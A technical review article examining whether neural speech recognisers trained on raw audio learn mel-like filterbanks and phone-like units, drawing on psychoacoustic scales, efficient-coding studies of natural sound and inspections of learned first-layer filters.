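# Do speech models relearn the mel filterbank and the phone? Evidence from learned audio front ends

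## Engineered speech features, phones and models trained on raw sound

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. For decades its first stage, the front end, was a fixed calculation designed by engineers. It measured the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, spaced according to human judgements of pitch. Since about 2015 researchers have also trained neural networks directly on the sound wave, and many of these networks have developed a first stage similar to the engineered one and internal categories similar to consonants and vowels. The question is how close these similarities are and how much of them the designers built in.

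### From sound wave to log-mel features

A digital speech recording is a list of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 per second. Vowels differ in how their energy spreads over frequency, which no single reading can show, so the engineered front end works on short stretches called windows. *Speech Signal Analysis*, a set of University of Edinburgh lectures by Shimodaira and Bell (2021), gives the standard window as about 25 ms long, or 400 readings, moving forward about 10 ms at a time. This length is a compromise, because a longer window separates nearby frequencies better but blurs events in time. The calculation also fades each window out at both ends, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that the speaker never produced.

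A Fourier transform then expresses the 400 readings as a sum of pure tones, here at multiples of 40 Hz. For each tone k it gives a complex number X[k], which records the tone's strength and its phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts. The squared magnitude |X[k]|² keeps the energy and discards the phase. Shimodaira and Bell describe phase as unimportant for recognition but add that not everyone agrees. A network that reads the waveform could in principle use the phase, while a log-mel system could not.

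Next the calculation pools the tones into bands:

Y[m] = Σₖ Wₘ[k] · |X[k]|²

Here Wₘ[k] is the weight of tone k in band m, and the weights of each band form a triangle. In the tutorial for SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, each triangle has height 1 at its centre and slopes down to 0 at the centres of the bands on either side, so neighbouring bands overlap. The last step takes the logarithm of every Y[m]. This compresses the range between quiet and loud sounds. It also makes recording conditions easier to handle, because a microphone that doubles the energy in a band only adds a constant to the logarithm.

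The number of bands has gradually increased. Shimodaira and Bell recommend about 20 for older statistical recognisers and 20 to 40 for neural ones. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (Vieting, Schlüter and Ney, 2023) uses 80, and the example in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a draft textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), has 128. With 80 bands, a second of speech goes from 16,000 readings to 8,000 numbers.

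Older systems went one step further, to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). These come from a cosine transform of the log energies. In the version of Davis and Mermelstein (1980), in *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences*, with 20 bands whose log energies are E₁ to E₂₀, the i-th coefficient is

cᵢ = Σₖ Eₖ · cos[i(k − ½)π/20]

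The low-numbered coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue, jaw and lips. Fine ripple from the vibration of the vocal folds goes mostly into the high-numbered coefficients, which engineers drop. Davis and Mermelstein had evidence that dropping them would lose little, because an earlier analysis of Dutch vowels from three speakers had found that six components accounted for 91.8% of the variation in 17 band energies. Those components looked much like cosine waves.

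The cosine step also reduces the strong correlation between neighbouring band energies, which mattered because many recognisers of that generation treated the numbers in a frame as independent. HTK's *Filterbank Analysis*, a manual page for a toolkit of the period, describes the step as "virtually mandatory" for such systems. Most neural networks went back to plain log-mel features because they do not need independent inputs.

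### The mel scale and its rivals

The usual formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mel is

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

At 1,000 Hz the bracketed term is 2.43 and its logarithm is 0.385, so the formula gives almost exactly 1,000 mel, the value the scale's inventors chose for that frequency. At 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency that a recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold, it gives 2,840 mel. Forty triangular bands over that range need 42 evenly spaced points (40 centres and two outer edges), about 69 mel apart.

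A gap of 69 mel spans more hertz at higher frequencies. Differentiating the formula, as *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations* (Chauhan and Pundhir, 2026) does, shows that one mel spans about 0.621 × (1 + f/700) Hz. The bands are therefore about 43 Hz apart at the bottom of the frequency range, 105 Hz apart at 1,000 Hz and about 290 Hz apart near 4,000 Hz.

The mel scale dates from 1937, when Stanley Smith Stevens, John Volkmann and Edwin Newman played listeners a tone and asked them to find another that sounded half as high. Their standard tones ran from 125 to 12,000 Hz. The experiments measured pitch, though some descriptions, including *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026), trace the scale to equal-loudness data. Stevens and Volkmann revised the curve in 1940. The formula came later as a convenient fit and is only approximate.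 It puts 4,000 Hz at 2,146 mel, while the 1940 curve puts it at about 2,250.

The mel scale is widely used but rests on very little evidence. The hearing researcher Richard Warren (2009), writing to a mailing list for the field, knew of only three mel studies, two of which used half-pitch judgements. Donald Greenwood, a student of Stevens who had worked on mel experiments in 1956, came to think that flaws in their design had biased the scale. When Elmasian and Birnbaum (1984) derived a pitch scale from listeners' comparisons of tones, it came out close to the musical scale, on which every octave is the same size, whereas octaves on the mel scale are very unequal below 1,000 Hz.

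Its standing in speech technology owes a good deal to Davis and Mermelstein. They recorded two men reading sentences that contained 52 short words, 676 syllables in total, and ran one template-matching recogniser on five different descriptions of the sound. Ten mel-based coefficients every 6.4 ms did best, with 96.5% of words correct for one speaker and 95.0% for the other. The competitors included the same kind of coefficients computed on a linear frequency scale, so the experiment provides evidence about frequency spacing. It was small, though, and the recogniser used templates from the same speaker it was tested on. Davis and Mermelstein cautioned that such a comparison applies directly only to the system used to make it.

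They expected mel to win because the ear's critical bands, the ranges of frequency within which sounds interfere with each other, widen as frequency rises. This reasoning is a little odd, because critical bands reflect the tuning of the inner ear, which a pitch scale captures only indirectly. Other scales are based on tuning itself. Eberhard Zwicker's Bark scale of 1961 divides the range of hearing into 24 critical bands. The equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB), from Brian Moore and Brian Glasberg, comes from experiments on how well noise hides a tone. It is the width of an idealised rectangular filter that would let through as much noise as the ear's own filter, about 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz.

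Gammatone filters usually take their spacing and widths from the ERB scale. A gammatone filter responds to a click with a short burst of tone that rises quickly and then fades, usually written as t³ · e^(−2πbt) · cos(2πft), where f sets the centre frequency and b the bandwidth. This shape imitates measured responses of the inner ear. The bandwidth of a mel triangle depends instead on how many triangles the engineer chooses, so using 80 rather than 40 makes each about half as wide.

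All of these scales are close to logarithmic at high frequencies but differ at lower ones. The ERB scale has the same form as the mel formula, with 229 in place of 700, so it stops being nearly linear at a much lower frequency. One way to see the effect is to place 40 filters at equal steps along each scale between 0 and 8,000 Hz and count how many are centred below 1,000 Hz.

| Spacing | Basis | Filters centred below 1,000 Hz |
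|---|---|---|
| Linear | equal steps in hertz | 5 |
| Mel | judgements of pitch | 14 |
| Bark | critical bands | 16 |
| ERB | masking of tones by noise | 19 |

All three perceptual scales look very different from linear spacing, but telling them apart takes a careful look at the region below 1,000 Hz.

It is less clear whether the choice among them matters in practice. Chauhan and Pundhir trained the same small recogniser on several front ends and 11 languages. For five tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words, 40 mel filters gave an error rate of 31.2% and 32 ERB-spaced filters gave 26.4%. They attribute the difference to mel's coarse resolution between 200 and 500 Hz, where voice pitch often lies. That explanation is doubtful. If both sets span 0 to 8,000 Hz, the ERB filters are about 57 Hz apart at 300 Hz and the mel filters about 61 Hz apart, and at 500 Hz the mel filters are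 closer together. Something else about the front ends, perhaps the shape of the filters, probably caused much of the difference.

### Why a convolution kernel is a filter

Networks that take the raw waveform as input usually begin with a convolutional layer, made up of short lists of weights called kernels. The layer slides each kernel along the signal and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the samples underneath and adds up the products (Jurafsky and Martin). The output is large wherever the signal has the same shape as the kernel.

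Now slide a kernel along a pure tone. Every output is a weighted sum of the tone's values at nearby moments, and a weighted sum of shifted copies of a sine wave is another sine wave of the same frequency. All the kernel can do to the tone is change its strength and delay it. Any recording is a sum of tones, and the convolution acts on each of them separately, so a kernel amounts to a list of how much it strengthens or weakens every frequency. That list is its frequency response, and one computes it by taking the Fourier transform of the weights:

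H(f) = |Σₙ wₙ · e^(−2πifn/16000)|

A kernel of equal weights averages neighbouring readings, so it passes only low frequencies. A kernel whose weights trace a few cycles of a 1,000 Hz wave passes frequencies around 1,000 Hz and weakens the rest, so it is a band-pass filter. The centre frequency is where H peaks. Bandwidth is usually the distance between the frequencies on either side of the peak where the response has dropped by 3 dB, to half the peak power.

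Training leaves the kernels in no particular order, so Vieting and colleagues sort them by peak frequency, break ties by the 3 dB points, and plot the responses side by side. On such a plot, evenly spaced filters form a straight diagonal, and mel-spaced filters form a curve that rises slowly at first and then more steeply.

The plots can mislead because sorting assigns every kernel a centre frequency, even one with two peaks or a broad hump. A kernel's length also limits how narrow its frequency band can be. A kernel of 160 weights covers 10 ms, which is too short to separate tones much less than 100 Hz apart, so its band cannot be as narrow as the lowest mel bands, whatever data it is trained on. The method works only for the first layer. After that layer the network applies a nonlinear function, so a pure tone no longer comes out as a pure tone, and researchers have to feed in test sounds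 and measure the output.

The architecture of models "trained on raw sound" resembles the engineered pipeline more than that phrase suggests. Vieting and colleagues compute their gammatone features entirely in the time domain. They run the waveform through the filters, smooth each output with a 25 ms window every 10 ms, and compress the result with a tenth root. A convolutional front end applies kernels, then a nonlinearity, then further layers that summarise over time and reduce the number of time steps. It therefore has all the parts of a filterbank before training starts, and training determines which frequencies the kernels pass.

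### Phones, phonemes and where the labels come from

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, define phones as speech sounds, the units phoneticians use to transcribe pronunciation. A phoneme is a class of phones that speakers of a language treat as the same sound when telling words apart. In American English, the [t] of "tea", the quick tap of the tongue in the middle of "water" and the catch in the throat that often ends "suit" are three phones but one phoneme, because swapping them never turns one English word into another.

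Phones also share properties. [b] and [p] are both made by blocking the air at the lips, but they differ in voicing, which is whether the vocal folds vibrate. [b] and [m] are both voiced and made at the lips, but for [m] the air escapes through the nose. Voicing, nasality, and where and how the mouth narrows are phonological features, and a handful of them is enough to tell apart most English consonants. A model could therefore represent phones as separate items or as bundles of features.

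To check a model against phones, a researcher has to know when each phone occurs. The classic resource is TIMIT, a corpus of 6,300 sentences read by 630 American speakers. Phoneticians transcribed the phones by hand, a program aligned them with the recordings, and people then corrected the boundaries. This is impractical for larger collections, so researchers rely on forced alignment. Given a recording and its transcript, the aligner looks up the expected phones of each word in a pronouncing dictionary and finds the start and end times that make this sequence most probable under an existing recogniser. If the speaker ended "suit" with a catch in the throat but the dictionary lists only [t], the label will still be [t].

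Engineered features can still influence a recogniser trained on raw sound, through the alignments used to train it. Vieting and colleagues point out that earlier waveform recognisers trained on fixed alignments that other systems had produced from spectral features. A network that received only raw sound therefore still learned to match time stamps from a model that used mel bands. This probably affects the network's timing more than the frequencies of its filters. Vieting and colleagues avoided the problem by training on transcripts alone, with a method that works out the timing during training.

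### wav2vec 2.0

Much of the evidence concerns wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a self-supervised model from Facebook AI that trains on speech without transcripts. Its feature encoder, a stack of seven convolutional layers, turns the waveform into one vector about every 20 ms, each covering 25 ms of sound. During training, the system hides about half of these vectors, in spans that average 300 ms, and passes the sequence to a Transformer, a network that can use the whole utterance to compute its output at each position. A separate module replaces each original vector with a pair of entries from a learned codebook, one from each of two lists of 320, which allows at most 102,400 combinations. At each hidden position, the model is trained to make the Transformer's output closer to the correct codebook entry than to 100 others taken from hidden positions elsewhere in the same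 recording. An extra term in the objective encourages the model to use all the entries about equally often. The codebook is learned along with the rest of the model, so the prediction targets are learned too. The objective contains no phones and no mel scale, but the model's designers chose the 25 ms span, which is also a common window length for mel features.

Afterwards the developers add an output layer and fine-tune the model on transcribed speech. They judge it by word error rate, the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the system's output into the correct transcript, as a percentage of the words in that transcript. If someone says "she had your dark suit" and the recogniser returns "she had a dark soot in", the output has two substitutions and one insertion against five words, an error rate of 60%. By 2024, according to Jurafsky and Martin,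 good systems were below 3% on audiobook recordings but still around 25% on dinner-party conversation picked up by distant microphones. Baevski and colleagues reached 4.8% on the easier audiobook test set with 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech and only ten minutes (48 recordings) of transcribed speech. The model must therefore have learned most of what it uses to tell words apart before it saw any text.

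### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that speech models rediscover human categories may mean that the learned filters are band-pass, that their spacing is mel-like, or that the model's internal units are phones. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, takes log-mel features as its input, so phone-like units inside it would not be evidence about learned filters. Another network could learn a mel filterbank and then map its output to words without representing phones.

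The claim that the filters are band-pass is the easiest to meet, because mel, Bark, ERB and linear filterbanks all consist of band-pass filters. Finding such filters in a network shows that it separates sound by frequency, but not how it divides the frequency range. The useful evidence is what share of the kernels have a single clear peak, and whether the network needs the rest.

Mel-like spacing is a stronger claim, and people often test it only against linear spacing. A curve that bends away from the straight diagonal rules out linear spacing, but ERB or Bark spacing would also produce a bend, and the table above shows that the differences are modest. Some designers also start training with mel-spaced filters. If those filters hardly move, their final spacing comes from the designers' choice of starting point.

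The claim that speech models relearn the phone concerns their deeper layers and has stronger and weaker versions. In the strongest, each internal unit corresponds to one phone. A weaker version is that each phone has several units, which differ according to its neighbours or the speaker. This is likely because wav2vec 2.0 has up to 102,400 codebook combinations, while the standard TIMIT test has 39 phone classes, and a phone usually lasts for several of the model's 20 ms steps. A still weaker version is that a simple classifier might be able to recover phones from the model's vectors even though no unit stands for them. None of these versions would establish whether the model relies on phones to recognise words, which can be tested only by altering the vectors and seeing what changes.

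## Theory: which filters encode natural sound most efficiently

Researchers can test how much of a mel-like front end comes from sound itself without using a speech recogniser. They work out which filters encode a set of recordings most efficiently, then compare those filters with the ear and the mel scale. This needs no transcripts and no frequency scale chosen in advance.

The theory goes back to the efficient coding hypothesis, which the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961. It holds that sensory systems reduce redundancy in nerve signals to make full use of their limited capacity (reviewed in Deloche (2020), *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech*). Two nerve fibres that always fire together carry no more information than one, but they use more energy. The best code depends on the sounds being encoded. *Efficiency measures* (DeWeese and Zador, 2006) compares the problem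 to describing musical instruments with only four words. "Guitar" and "drums" would be useful for a rock band, and "brass" and "woodwind" for an orchestra.

### Independent component analysis

Take a window of 128 samples, which lasts 8 ms at 16,000 samples per second, and write it as a list x. A set of 128 filters turns it into 128 outputs, y = Wx, where each row of the matrix W is one filter. With as many outputs as samples the calculation normally loses nothing and one can run it backwards, so W only determines how the outputs share the information. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the W that makes the outputs as statistically independent as possible. The quantity to minimise is the mutual information

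M = Σᵢ H(yᵢ) − H(y)

Here H(yᵢ) is the entropy of one output, roughly the number of bits needed to encode that output alone, and H(y) is the number needed to encode all the outputs together. M is zero only when knowing some of the outputs doesn't help predict the others. This is a stricter condition than zero correlation, because two uncorrelated outputs can still tend to be large at the same moments, which ICA treats as redundancy.

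In practice researchers also assume a distribution for the outputs. For speech they usually choose a sparse one, in which most values lie near zero and a few are large. With that assumption Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, use the update rule

ΔW ∝ [I − sign(y) yᵀ] W

where I is the identity matrix and the bracket is an average over many windows. The filters stop changing when the sign of one output no longer helps to predict the value of another. Stilp and Assgari start W as the identity matrix, so that each filter begins as a single sample with no frequency selectivity at all. Frequency appears nowhere in the rule. The researcher does choose the window length, and 8 ms limits the frequency resolution to about 125 Hz.

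### Lewicki's analysis of natural sounds

In 2002 Michael Lewicki applied ICA to three kinds of recording: animal vocalisations, environmental sounds such as breaking branches and dripping water, and read American English. The speech was 100 sentences from TIMIT, about four minutes in total. He used ICA to learn 128 filters from windows of about 8 ms, without constraining their shape.

Filters learned from animal calls resembled those of a Fourier transform, which last for most of the window and all have about the same bandwidth. Filters learned from environmental sounds were closer to those of a wavelet transform, in which high-frequency filters are shorter than low-frequency ones and pass a wider band. The difference comes from the trade-off between time and frequency resolution. Fine frequency resolution suits a long, steady call. A snapping twig is over almost at once and spreads its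 energy over many frequencies, so a short, broad filter can capture it in one large output. Speech has both sustained and abrupt sounds, and its filters fell in between, as did those for a mixture of two parts environmental sound to one part vocalisations.

Lewicki then compared the sharpness of the filters with recordings from the auditory nerve of cats. Sharpness, or Q₁₀, is a filter's centre frequency divided by its bandwidth 10 dB below the peak. A filter centred on 4,000 Hz whose response has dropped by 10 dB at 3,500 and 4,500 Hz has a Q₁₀ of 4. In the cat, Q₁₀ rises with centre frequency. Filters learned from speech and from the mixture followed much the same trend, but Q₁₀ rose too steeply in those learned from animal calls alone and not steeply enough in those learned from environmental sounds alone.

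Deloche gives a compact formula for these trends, based on ICA studies in which the fitted lines mostly cross near a Q₁₀ of 2 at 1,000 Hz:

Q₁₀ = 2 · (f/1000)^β, so that bandwidth = 500 · (f/1000)^(1−β) Hz

With β = 1 every filter has the same bandwidth, as in a Fourier transform, and with β = 0 the bandwidth is proportional to frequency, as in a wavelet transform. Deloche puts β at 0.7 to 0.8 for speech and about 0.6 for the mammalian cochlea. At 8,000 Hz the formula gives a bandwidth of about 840 Hz for speech (β = 0.75) and 1,150 Hz for the cochlea, so the two are similar but do not match.

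Lewicki used two controls to narrow down where the filters come from. The first was principal component analysis, which only removes correlation. Correlations between samples depend only on the average power spectrum, and when windows start at arbitrary moments the principal components are close to sine waves that fill the window. None are short high-frequency filters, so correlation alone cannot explain those filters. The second control was sparse noise, random values that are mostly small and occasionally large. When samples are already independent, ICA's best filters each select a single sample. Band-pass filters are therefore not a by-product of the algorithm or of its assumption that outputs are sparse.

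According to Stilp and Assgari, Lewicki noted that filters learned from a single speaker fitted that person's harmonic structure, not speech in general. Matching the cat's auditory filters requires training on a variety of voices.

### Equal power and the 1/f spectrum

There is a simpler explanation for why filters should widen with frequency. Many natural sounds have less power at higher frequencies, and a common approximation is that power per hertz falls as 1/f. Suppose each band should receive the same total power. The power between f₁ and f₂ is

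P = ∫ (C/f) df = C · ln(f₂/f₁)

which depends only on the ratio of the two edges. The bands 500–1,000 Hz and 4,000–8,000 Hz contain equal power although one is eight times as wide. Bands of equal power must therefore be equal steps on a logarithmic scale, with bandwidth proportional to frequency. The same reasoning works backwards for mel. Mel bands widen in proportion to 700 + f, so they would receive equal power from a spectrum that falls as 1/(700 + f), which is nearly flat at low frequencies and approaches 1/f at high ones.

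*The Efficient Coding of Speech* (Guevara Erra and Gervain, 2016) attributes the widening of its ICA filters with frequency to the 1/f spectrum. Lewicki considered this explanation in 2002 and, according to Deloche, concluded that the spectrum and the filter widths are unconnected. Lewicki was probably right. Filters that each passed equal power under a 1/f spectrum would have a constant Q₁₀ (β = 0), but Q₁₀ rises with frequency in both the cat and the filters learned from speech. Animal calls and environmental sounds also have similar average spectra, yet ICA produces different filters for them.

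Another, mathematical reason is that multiplying an output by a constant does not change how independent it is of the others, so ICA can even out the power of its outputs by amplifying the weak ones, whatever their bandwidth.

The 1/f approximation is also doubtful for speech. In the 1975 paper usually cited for it, Richard Voss and John Clarke measured slow fluctuations in loudness and pitch, not the spectrum of the sound wave. Deloche estimates that the speech spectrum falls by about 5 dB per octave, compared with 3 dB for 1/f. With that slope, bands of equal power would have to become about 3.2 times as wide with each doubling of frequency, but the filters that ICA learns from speech become only about 1.2 times as wide.

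### A code made of spikes

ICA on fixed windows needs near-copies of each short filter at different positions, because a click can fall anywhere in the window. A complete set of 128 filters therefore fills up with high-frequency ones, whether or not those frequencies matter. This makes Lewicki's result good evidence about bandwidths but poor evidence about frequency spacing, which matters most for a comparison with mel.

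Smith and Lewicki (2004), in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, got rid of the windows. They describe a whole recording as a sum of short waveforms, or kernels, that can start at any moment:

x(t) = Σₘ Σᵢ sₘᵢ · φₘ(t − τₘᵢ) + noise

Here φₘ is the m-th kernel, and sₘᵢ and τₘᵢ are the strength and time of its i-th use. Each use represents a small burst of spikes in the auditory nerve. To encode a sound, the algorithm compares every kernel with the signal at every position, records the strength and time of the best match, and subtracts it. It repeats this on what is left until the best match falls below a threshold. During learning, the algorithm adjusts each kernel towards the part of the signal left unexplained at the times it used that kernel.

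Smith and Lewicki trained 30 kernels on TIMIT sentences. The kernels began as random noise 100 samples long, about 6 ms, and could grow or shrink. All became band-pass filters with a sharp attack and a slow decay, which is the general form of a gammatone filter. ICA filters are closer to symmetrical. The kernels' centre frequencies were spread roughly logarithmically, as they are in the cochlea.

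Smith and Lewicki compared the kernels with estimates of how individual cat nerve fibres filter sound, which physiologists obtain by playing noise and averaging the stretch of it just before each spike. The correlation with a fibre's response was above 0.8 for 25 of the 30 kernels and above 0.5 for the other five. These figures somewhat overstate the match, because Smith and Lewicki chose the closest fibre for each kernel from a large collection and aligned the two by hand. The kernels and fibres also agree in how bandwidth changes with frequency across the whole set, which is harder to produce by selection.

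They also measured how many bits each code needs to reconstruct speech. Between 10 and 20 kilobits per second, the learned kernels gave about twice the fidelity of Fourier or wavelet codes and did slightly better than gammatone kernels. Above 60 kilobits per second, Fourier and wavelet codes were much better. The ear-like kernels are therefore efficient for describing speech compactly, and a compact description is probably closer to what a recogniser needs than an exact copy of the waveform.

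In *Efficient auditory coding*, Smith and Lewicki (2006) extended the spike code to natural sounds in general, combining animal vocalisations with brief environmental sounds, such as cracking twigs, and continuous ones, such as rain. According to lecture slides from UC San Diego (2018), training from different random starts gave similar kernels. The repetition matters because a single run could have settled on one of many equally good solutions.

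### Other languages and individual speech sounds

All the speech so far was American English. Stilp and Assgari ran ICA on fifteen languages, including Mandarin, Xhosa, Tahitian and Ju|'hoan, using about ten minutes of recording for most of them. Results were stable across ten repetitions per language. In every language Q₁₀ rose with centre frequency, generally at about the rate found in the cat. For several languages the filters were somewhat sharper than the cat's at all frequencies. Stilp and Assgari connect this with evidence, still disputed, that human cochlear tuning is sharper than that of other mammals.

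The exceptions are hard to interpret. Swedish had a steeper trend than any other language, but its recordings came from one speaker, as did those of four other languages. Mandarin had 87 speakers and Xhosa 11, and both had clear trends. Stilp and Assgari also judged the similarity to the cat data by eye, without a statistical test, so their study supports a broad resemblance but cannot rule out modest differences between languages.

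Guevara Erra and Gervain did find differences between languages. They drew 10,000 windows of 128 samples from each of seven languages, with four female speakers per language. Sharpness rose most steeply in Spanish and least steeply in Marathi, and each of these two differed from all the other languages. The slope was lower in languages where vowels take up more of the speaking time (a correlation of −0.84 over the seven languages), the opposite of what one would expect if vowels behaved like animal calls.

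This suggested that consonants were responsible, and Guevara Erra and Gervain tested the idea with synthetic speech. In one version they replaced every vowel with [a] and every consonant with [s]. In another, they replaced each consonant with one from its own class, so all stops (consonants such as [p] and [k] that block the air completely) became [t] and all nasals became [n]. The all-[s] version gave steeper slopes than the original in all four languages they tried. The version that kept the classes was available for only two languages, and its slope was very close to the original in Dutch and somewhat steeper in Japanese. The slope seems to depend on how abrupt a language's consonants are.

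Deloche studied individual speech sounds using fixed filters rather than learned ones. He built 30 sets of 600 filters, with β ranging from 0.3 to 1.2, and tested which set described each 16 ms slice of English speech with the least total activity. Stops were short bursts followed by hiss. The best β was lowest in the burst, which calls for good time resolution, and rose toward 1 in the hiss. For the sustained hiss of [s], it was above 1.

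The best β for vowels was only about 0.6, which is surprising because they are the most obviously musical part of speech. Deloche attributes this to the vocal folds exciting the mouth in short pulses and open lips letting the resonances die away quickly, which makes good time resolution valuable. Vowels are also loud, and over most of speech the best β falls as intensity rises. The filters of a living cochlea likewise broaden at high sound levels, so a fixed filterbank only approximates the ear.

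Deloche compared sets of filters using a cost function that is only a rough measure of coding efficiency. For speech as a whole, the worst set's cost was only about 1% higher than the best set's. Among the broad classes of sound, the gap was largest for nasals, at 2.1%, and for the single sound [s] it reached 4%. Gaps this small suggest that quite different bandwidths encode speech almost equally well.

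### Two stages of bandwidth scaling

He, Stevenson and Escabí (2023), in *Two stages of bandwidth scaling drives efficient neural coding of natural sounds*, revisit the power argument using fixed filters rather than learning them. They took 664 gammatone filters with the ERB bandwidths described in the previous section, spaced them logarithmically from 100 Hz to 10 kHz, and measured their effect on 4.8 hours of sound in 28 natural categories, with white noise for reference.

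He and colleagues measure efficiency by how evenly a sound's power spreads over the filters. They treat the share of power in each filter as a probability, compute the entropy, and divide by the largest possible value, so that 1 means a perfectly even spread. Natural sounds scored 0.88 on average with the ear-like filters and 0.75 with a Fourier analysis whose bands were 30 Hz wide. White noise scored lower with the ear-like filters (0.93) than with the Fourier analysis (1.00), because its power is already even across equal bands. Adding the gain from wider bands to the average Fourier spectrum predicted the average ear-like spectrum with an average error of 0.75 dB. When they removed the widening, the spectrum was no longer flattened.

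The balance again depends on the mixture. Animal vocalisations alone put too much power in the high-frequency filters and background sounds alone put too little, and these errors roughly cancelled when the two were combined. The two kinds of sound had almost the same average spectrum on a linear scale, which was the evidence against the equal-power account of Lewicki's filters.

In the second stage, neurons in the auditory midbrain pick out modulation, the slower rise and fall of energy within and across bands. Their filters also have bandwidths proportional to the frequency they respond to. The spread of modulation power scored 0.98 after both stages, compared with 0.82 after the cochlear stage alone. A log-mel front end has no such stage, so a network would have to develop it in later layers.

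He and colleagues show that filters that widen with frequency even out the power of natural sound. This does not establish that the filters widen for that reason. The study compared ear-like filters with filters of constant width, not with the many possibilities in between, and a simple gain on each channel would also flatten the spectrum.

### What a trained network should learn

These studies give good reason to expect a network that reads the waveform to learn band-pass kernels whose bandwidth increases with frequency, probably with a quick onset and a slower decay, but no reason to expect the mel formula. The table shows the predicted ratio of filter bandwidth at 8,000 Hz to bandwidth at 1,000 Hz, calculated from the formulas and exponents above.

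| Filters | Width at 8,000 Hz relative to 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|
| Constant width (Fourier) | 1.0 |
| Best for speech, β of 0.7 to 0.8 (Deloche) | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Mammalian cochlea, β of 0.6 (Deloche) | 2.3 |
| Mel triangles | 5.1 |
| ERB | 6.7 |
| Equal power from a 1/f spectrum | 8.0 |

Mel filters widen much faster with frequency than the filters that encode speech most efficiently. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the cochlear figure comes from nerve recordings in animals and the ERB figure from human listeners. Even so, ICA on speech would not explain why a network ended up with mel bandwidths.

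The theory is least useful below 1,000 Hz, where the perceptual scales differ most. The 8 ms window is too short to resolve narrow bands there, and Deloche filtered out everything below 1,500 Hz. The spike code covers low frequencies, but its 30 kernels are hardly enough to distinguish mel spacing from Bark or ERB spacing.

ICA also aims to preserve the whole waveform, including the speaker's identity and the noise in the room, both of which a recogniser benefits from discarding. Some evidence suggests that efficient filters still help with recognition. *Efficient auditory coding* summarises two experiments that used speech processed to imitate a cochlear implant, in which noise replaces the fine detail within each frequency band. Listeners recognised sentences and syllables more accurately when the bands came from efficient coding than when they followed the standard map of the cochlea.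 The advantage was largest for abrupt sounds.

Because the most efficient filters depend on the training sounds, the same network should learn different filters from clean speech, noisy speech and music, with smaller differences between languages. This prediction is more useful than any particular curve. But Deloche's optimum is so shallow that the choice of starting filters or kernel length could easily outweigh these effects.

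Speech and the ear could match because hearing adapted to speech or because speech adapted to hearing. Filters learned from human speech resemble the tuning of the cat's auditory nerve, although cats did not evolve to listen to people. Lewicki suggested that hearing adapted first to the general mixture of natural sounds and that speech later evolved to suit the ear. The physics of the vocal tract also limits what speech can sound like, and nobody has separated the two influences. If Lewicki is right, a network trained only on speech may learn ear-like filters because human hearing shaped speech.

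## Inspection: the filters that recognisers learn from a random start

One way to test the predictions of efficient coding on a speech recogniser is to train it from random weights on the waveform and then look at its first layer. Researchers have done this since the early 2010s. Most of the learned filters are band-pass, with more at low frequencies than at high ones. It is harder to determine how closely their spacing follows the mel scale.

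### From kernel to plot

Golik, Tüske and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling of Raw Time Signal in LVCSR*, draw the sorted plot described earlier, with one row for each kernel's frequency response. They pad each kernel's 256 weights with zeros before the Fourier transform. This makes the curve smoother, but the weights cover only 16 ms, so the kernel still cannot separate tones less than about 62.5 Hz apart.

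To compare the result with mel, one also needs the centres of a mel filterbank with the same number of filters, N. On a range of 0 to 8,000 Hz, which is 2,840 mel wide, the i-th centre is at

mᵢ = 2840 · i/(N + 1) mel, or fᵢ = 700 · (10^(mᵢ/2595) − 1) Hz

With 40 filters, the 20th is at about 1,690 Hz on the mel scale and about 3,900 Hz with linear spacing.

Sorting the filters by peak frequency always produces a rising curve, so the evidence is in how the curve bends. An untrained kernel has random weights with no preferred frequency, so its peak can fall almost anywhere in the range, and a sorted plot of untrained kernels is close to a straight diagonal. A clear bend in a network that started at random therefore comes from training.

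Sorting hides more than the shapeless kernels mentioned earlier. Two kernels tuned to 500 Hz but a quarter of a cycle apart in phase take up two rows, which looks like finer frequency spacing even though the pair cannot separate any frequencies that one of them alone could not. Every row has the same height whether or not the later layers use that kernel, and the plot does not show the order of the kernels in the network.

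### History: 2011 to 2015

In 2011 Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to assign high probability to its training data, on raw waveforms and fed its outputs to a separate phone recogniser. Hoshen, Weiss and Wilson, in *Speech Acoustic Modeling from Raw Multichannel Waveforms*, report that the machine's filters resembled their own, which were mostly band-pass and wider at higher frequencies. Such machines usually start from small random weights. This one learned its filters without transcripts, so alignments made with mel features could not have influenced them.

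Palaz, Collobert and Magimai.-Doss (2013), in *Estimating Phoneme Class Conditional Probabilities from Raw Speech Signal*, trained a convolutional network on TIMIT to classify phones directly from the waveform. Their best network had 90 first-layer kernels, each 10 samples (0.6 ms) long. A kernel that short cannot separate tones less than about 1,600 Hz apart, and a 40-band mel filterbank has 19 filters below 1,600 Hz. The first layer therefore could not have become a mel filterbank, and later layers had to provide the finer frequency resolution. The paper shows the responses of five randomly chosen filters and notes that each responded to different frequency bands. It does not report the starting weights.

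Tüske, Golik and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University used no convolution in *Acoustic modeling with deep neural networks using raw time signal for LVCSR* (2014). They fed the waveform to a fully connected network, in which each first-layer unit has its own weight for every sample in the window. A unit that detects a burst of 1,000 Hz at the start of the window cannot detect the same burst at the end, so the network needs many shifted copies of each filter, as ICA does on fixed windows. The network still learned band-pass filters from what Hoshen and colleagues describe as a random start. Golik and colleagues later counted about 75% of the units as relatively narrow band-pass filters. Tüske and colleagues tried starting the layer from an auditory filterbank only afterwards.

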